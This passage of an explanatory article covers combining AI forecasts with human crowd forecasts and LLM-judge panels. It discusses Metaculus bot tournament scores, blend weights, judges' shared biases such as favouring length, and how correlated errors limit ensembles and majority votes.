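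In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, until the score leveled off at about 50 members. In the summer tournament, according to Wilson, the top ten bots scored −0.26 and all 274 together scored −12.08. The latter score means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did.

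The median of 274 bots follows the typical bot, which is much less accurate than the best ones. Many of the bots are also near copies of one another. In the spring, Metaculus ran 65 bots that used the same prompt with different models, and most of them used the same news service. The weaker bots' forecasts may still contain useful information, but a median cannot extract it because it weights good and bad bots equally.

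Similar errors may also explain why teams of ten did no better than teams of two. Among the independent bot makers who answered a survey after the spring tournament, those with the ten best bots all said they used a recent GPT-5 model for the final forecast. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement each other, instead of adding the next bot on the leaderboard. The differences among small teams are too noisy to identify a best size.

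### More accurate AIs agree more with people

As AI forecasts improve, they may become less useful to a human crowd. A 2026 study by Jeddi and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, found that more accurate language models tend to make forecasts that correlate more closely with those of human crowds. This can happen without copying, because two forecasters who read the same public evidence and interpret it well will reach similar probabilities.

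The implications for a hybrid of people and AI depend on how quickly the disagreement shrinks relative to the gap in accuracy. With the best weight w, blending lowers the crowd's Brier score by Dw². The table applies this formula to three invented AIs and a crowd that scores 0.150.

| AI | AI's Brier score | D | Best weight on the AI | Improvement in the crowd's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, often disagrees | 0.180 | 0.056 | 0.23 | 0.0030 |
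| More accurate, rarely disagrees | 0.155 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| More accurate, often disagrees | 0.155 | 0.050 | 0.45 | 0.0101 |

Replacing the AI in the first row with the one in the second would improve the leaderboard score but remove four fifths of the benefit to the crowd. A developer who wants to improve a crowd's forecasts should therefore choose the AI by how much it improves the blend. Greater accuracy still helps the blend if it comes from sources or analysis that the crowd doesn't use.

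The correlation between two sets of forecasts is not enough to calculate the weight, because it doesn't measure how often they are wrong together. It can also rise just because both become more accurate. Testing whether the AI still improves the hybrid requires either a regression on outcomes or the two Brier scores together with D.

### Panels of judges

The same arithmetic applies to panels of LLM judges. Suppose each judge's score is Q + L + u, where Q is the answer's quality, L is its length and u is the judge's own random error. All three are independent and have a variance of 1. Averaging the panel's scores reduces u but does not change L. The table shows how much of the variance in quality the panel's average score explains, alone and in a regression with length.

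| Number of judges | Panel alone | Panel and length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 100% |

One judge plus a word count does as well as an unlimited panel of judges without the word count. Once the regression includes length, adding judges helps far more, because averaging can cancel the remaining errors.

AI judges share some errors. For example, Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six of their judges favored bold text. Rangel and Davalos found that averaging their three best essay-grading models and recalibrating the result hardly improved on the best single model, while adding essay length helped much more.

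Majority votes are especially misleading when judges fail on the same cases. Suppose nine judges are each right on 70% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. But suppose that on 20% of comparisons the worse answer looks so polished that every judge chooses it. On the rest, each judge is right 87.5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each judge is still right on 70% of comparisons, but the majority is right on only about 80%, and adding similar judges cannot raise it above 80%.

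When the polished answers are included, the nine judges' unanimous verdicts are right only 55% of the time, because the judges are most likely to agree on the cases that mislead them all. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong. A developer who sends only split decisions to human raters would never find the unanimous mistakes.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample that includes unanimous cases, then count how often pairs of judges are wrong together. Two independent judges, each with 70% accuracy, would both be wrong on 9% of comparisons. In the example with polished answers, both judges are wrong on 21%. A high rate of shared errors is a reason to look for a different kind of evidence, such as running code to check whether it works.

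### More AIs, the baseline or better weights

A user with an AI forecast can add more AI forecasts, include the baseline, or learn weights from past outcomes. To compare these options, suppose the AI in the running example forecasts x₂ + u, where u is noise that differs between runs and has a variance of 0.25. The AI has information that the baseline lacks, but reports it imprecisely.

| Method | Mean squared error |
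|---|---|
| One run of the AI | 2.25 |
| Average of ten runs | 2.03 |
| Ten runs and the baseline, with 11 equal votes | 1.85 |
| Baseline alone | 1.50 |
| Average of ten runs, then averaged equally with the baseline | 1.38 |
| Average of ten runs and the baseline, with the right free weights | 1.02 |

Averaging extra runs removes most of the noise, but noise is a small part of the AI's error. Adding the baseline to ten runs as an equal eleventh member gives it too little weight, and the result is worse than the baseline alone. Averaging the runs first and then giving that average and the baseline half the weight each works much better and requires no past outcomes. Weights fitted to past outcomes achieve nearly all of the possible improvement.

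Averaging similar forecasts before fitting also keeps estimation error low, because the regression estimates only one weight for the AI and one for the baseline. Estimating eleven separate weights would produce several times as much error. If there are several kinds of AI, the user can average the forecasts within each group of similar ones and enter each average in the regression. Judges' scores can be averaged and entered the same way, alongside length and other surface features.

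These gains depend on the AI having information that the baseline lacks. In *ForecastGym*, the average of four models had no measurable weight when combined with the market price, and adding a fifth model with the same search results would probably not have changed that. Better search is more promising there than a larger ensemble.

When few outcomes are available, a small fixed weight on the AI is a reasonable compromise. If D is 0.05 and the best weight on the AI is zero, giving it 20% raises the Brier score by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. If the best weight is 40%, the same 20% lowers the score by 0.006. As more questions resolve, the user can move from the fixed weight toward an estimated one. That weight needs to be estimated on questions similar to those it will be used for, with forecasts made before the outcomes were known.
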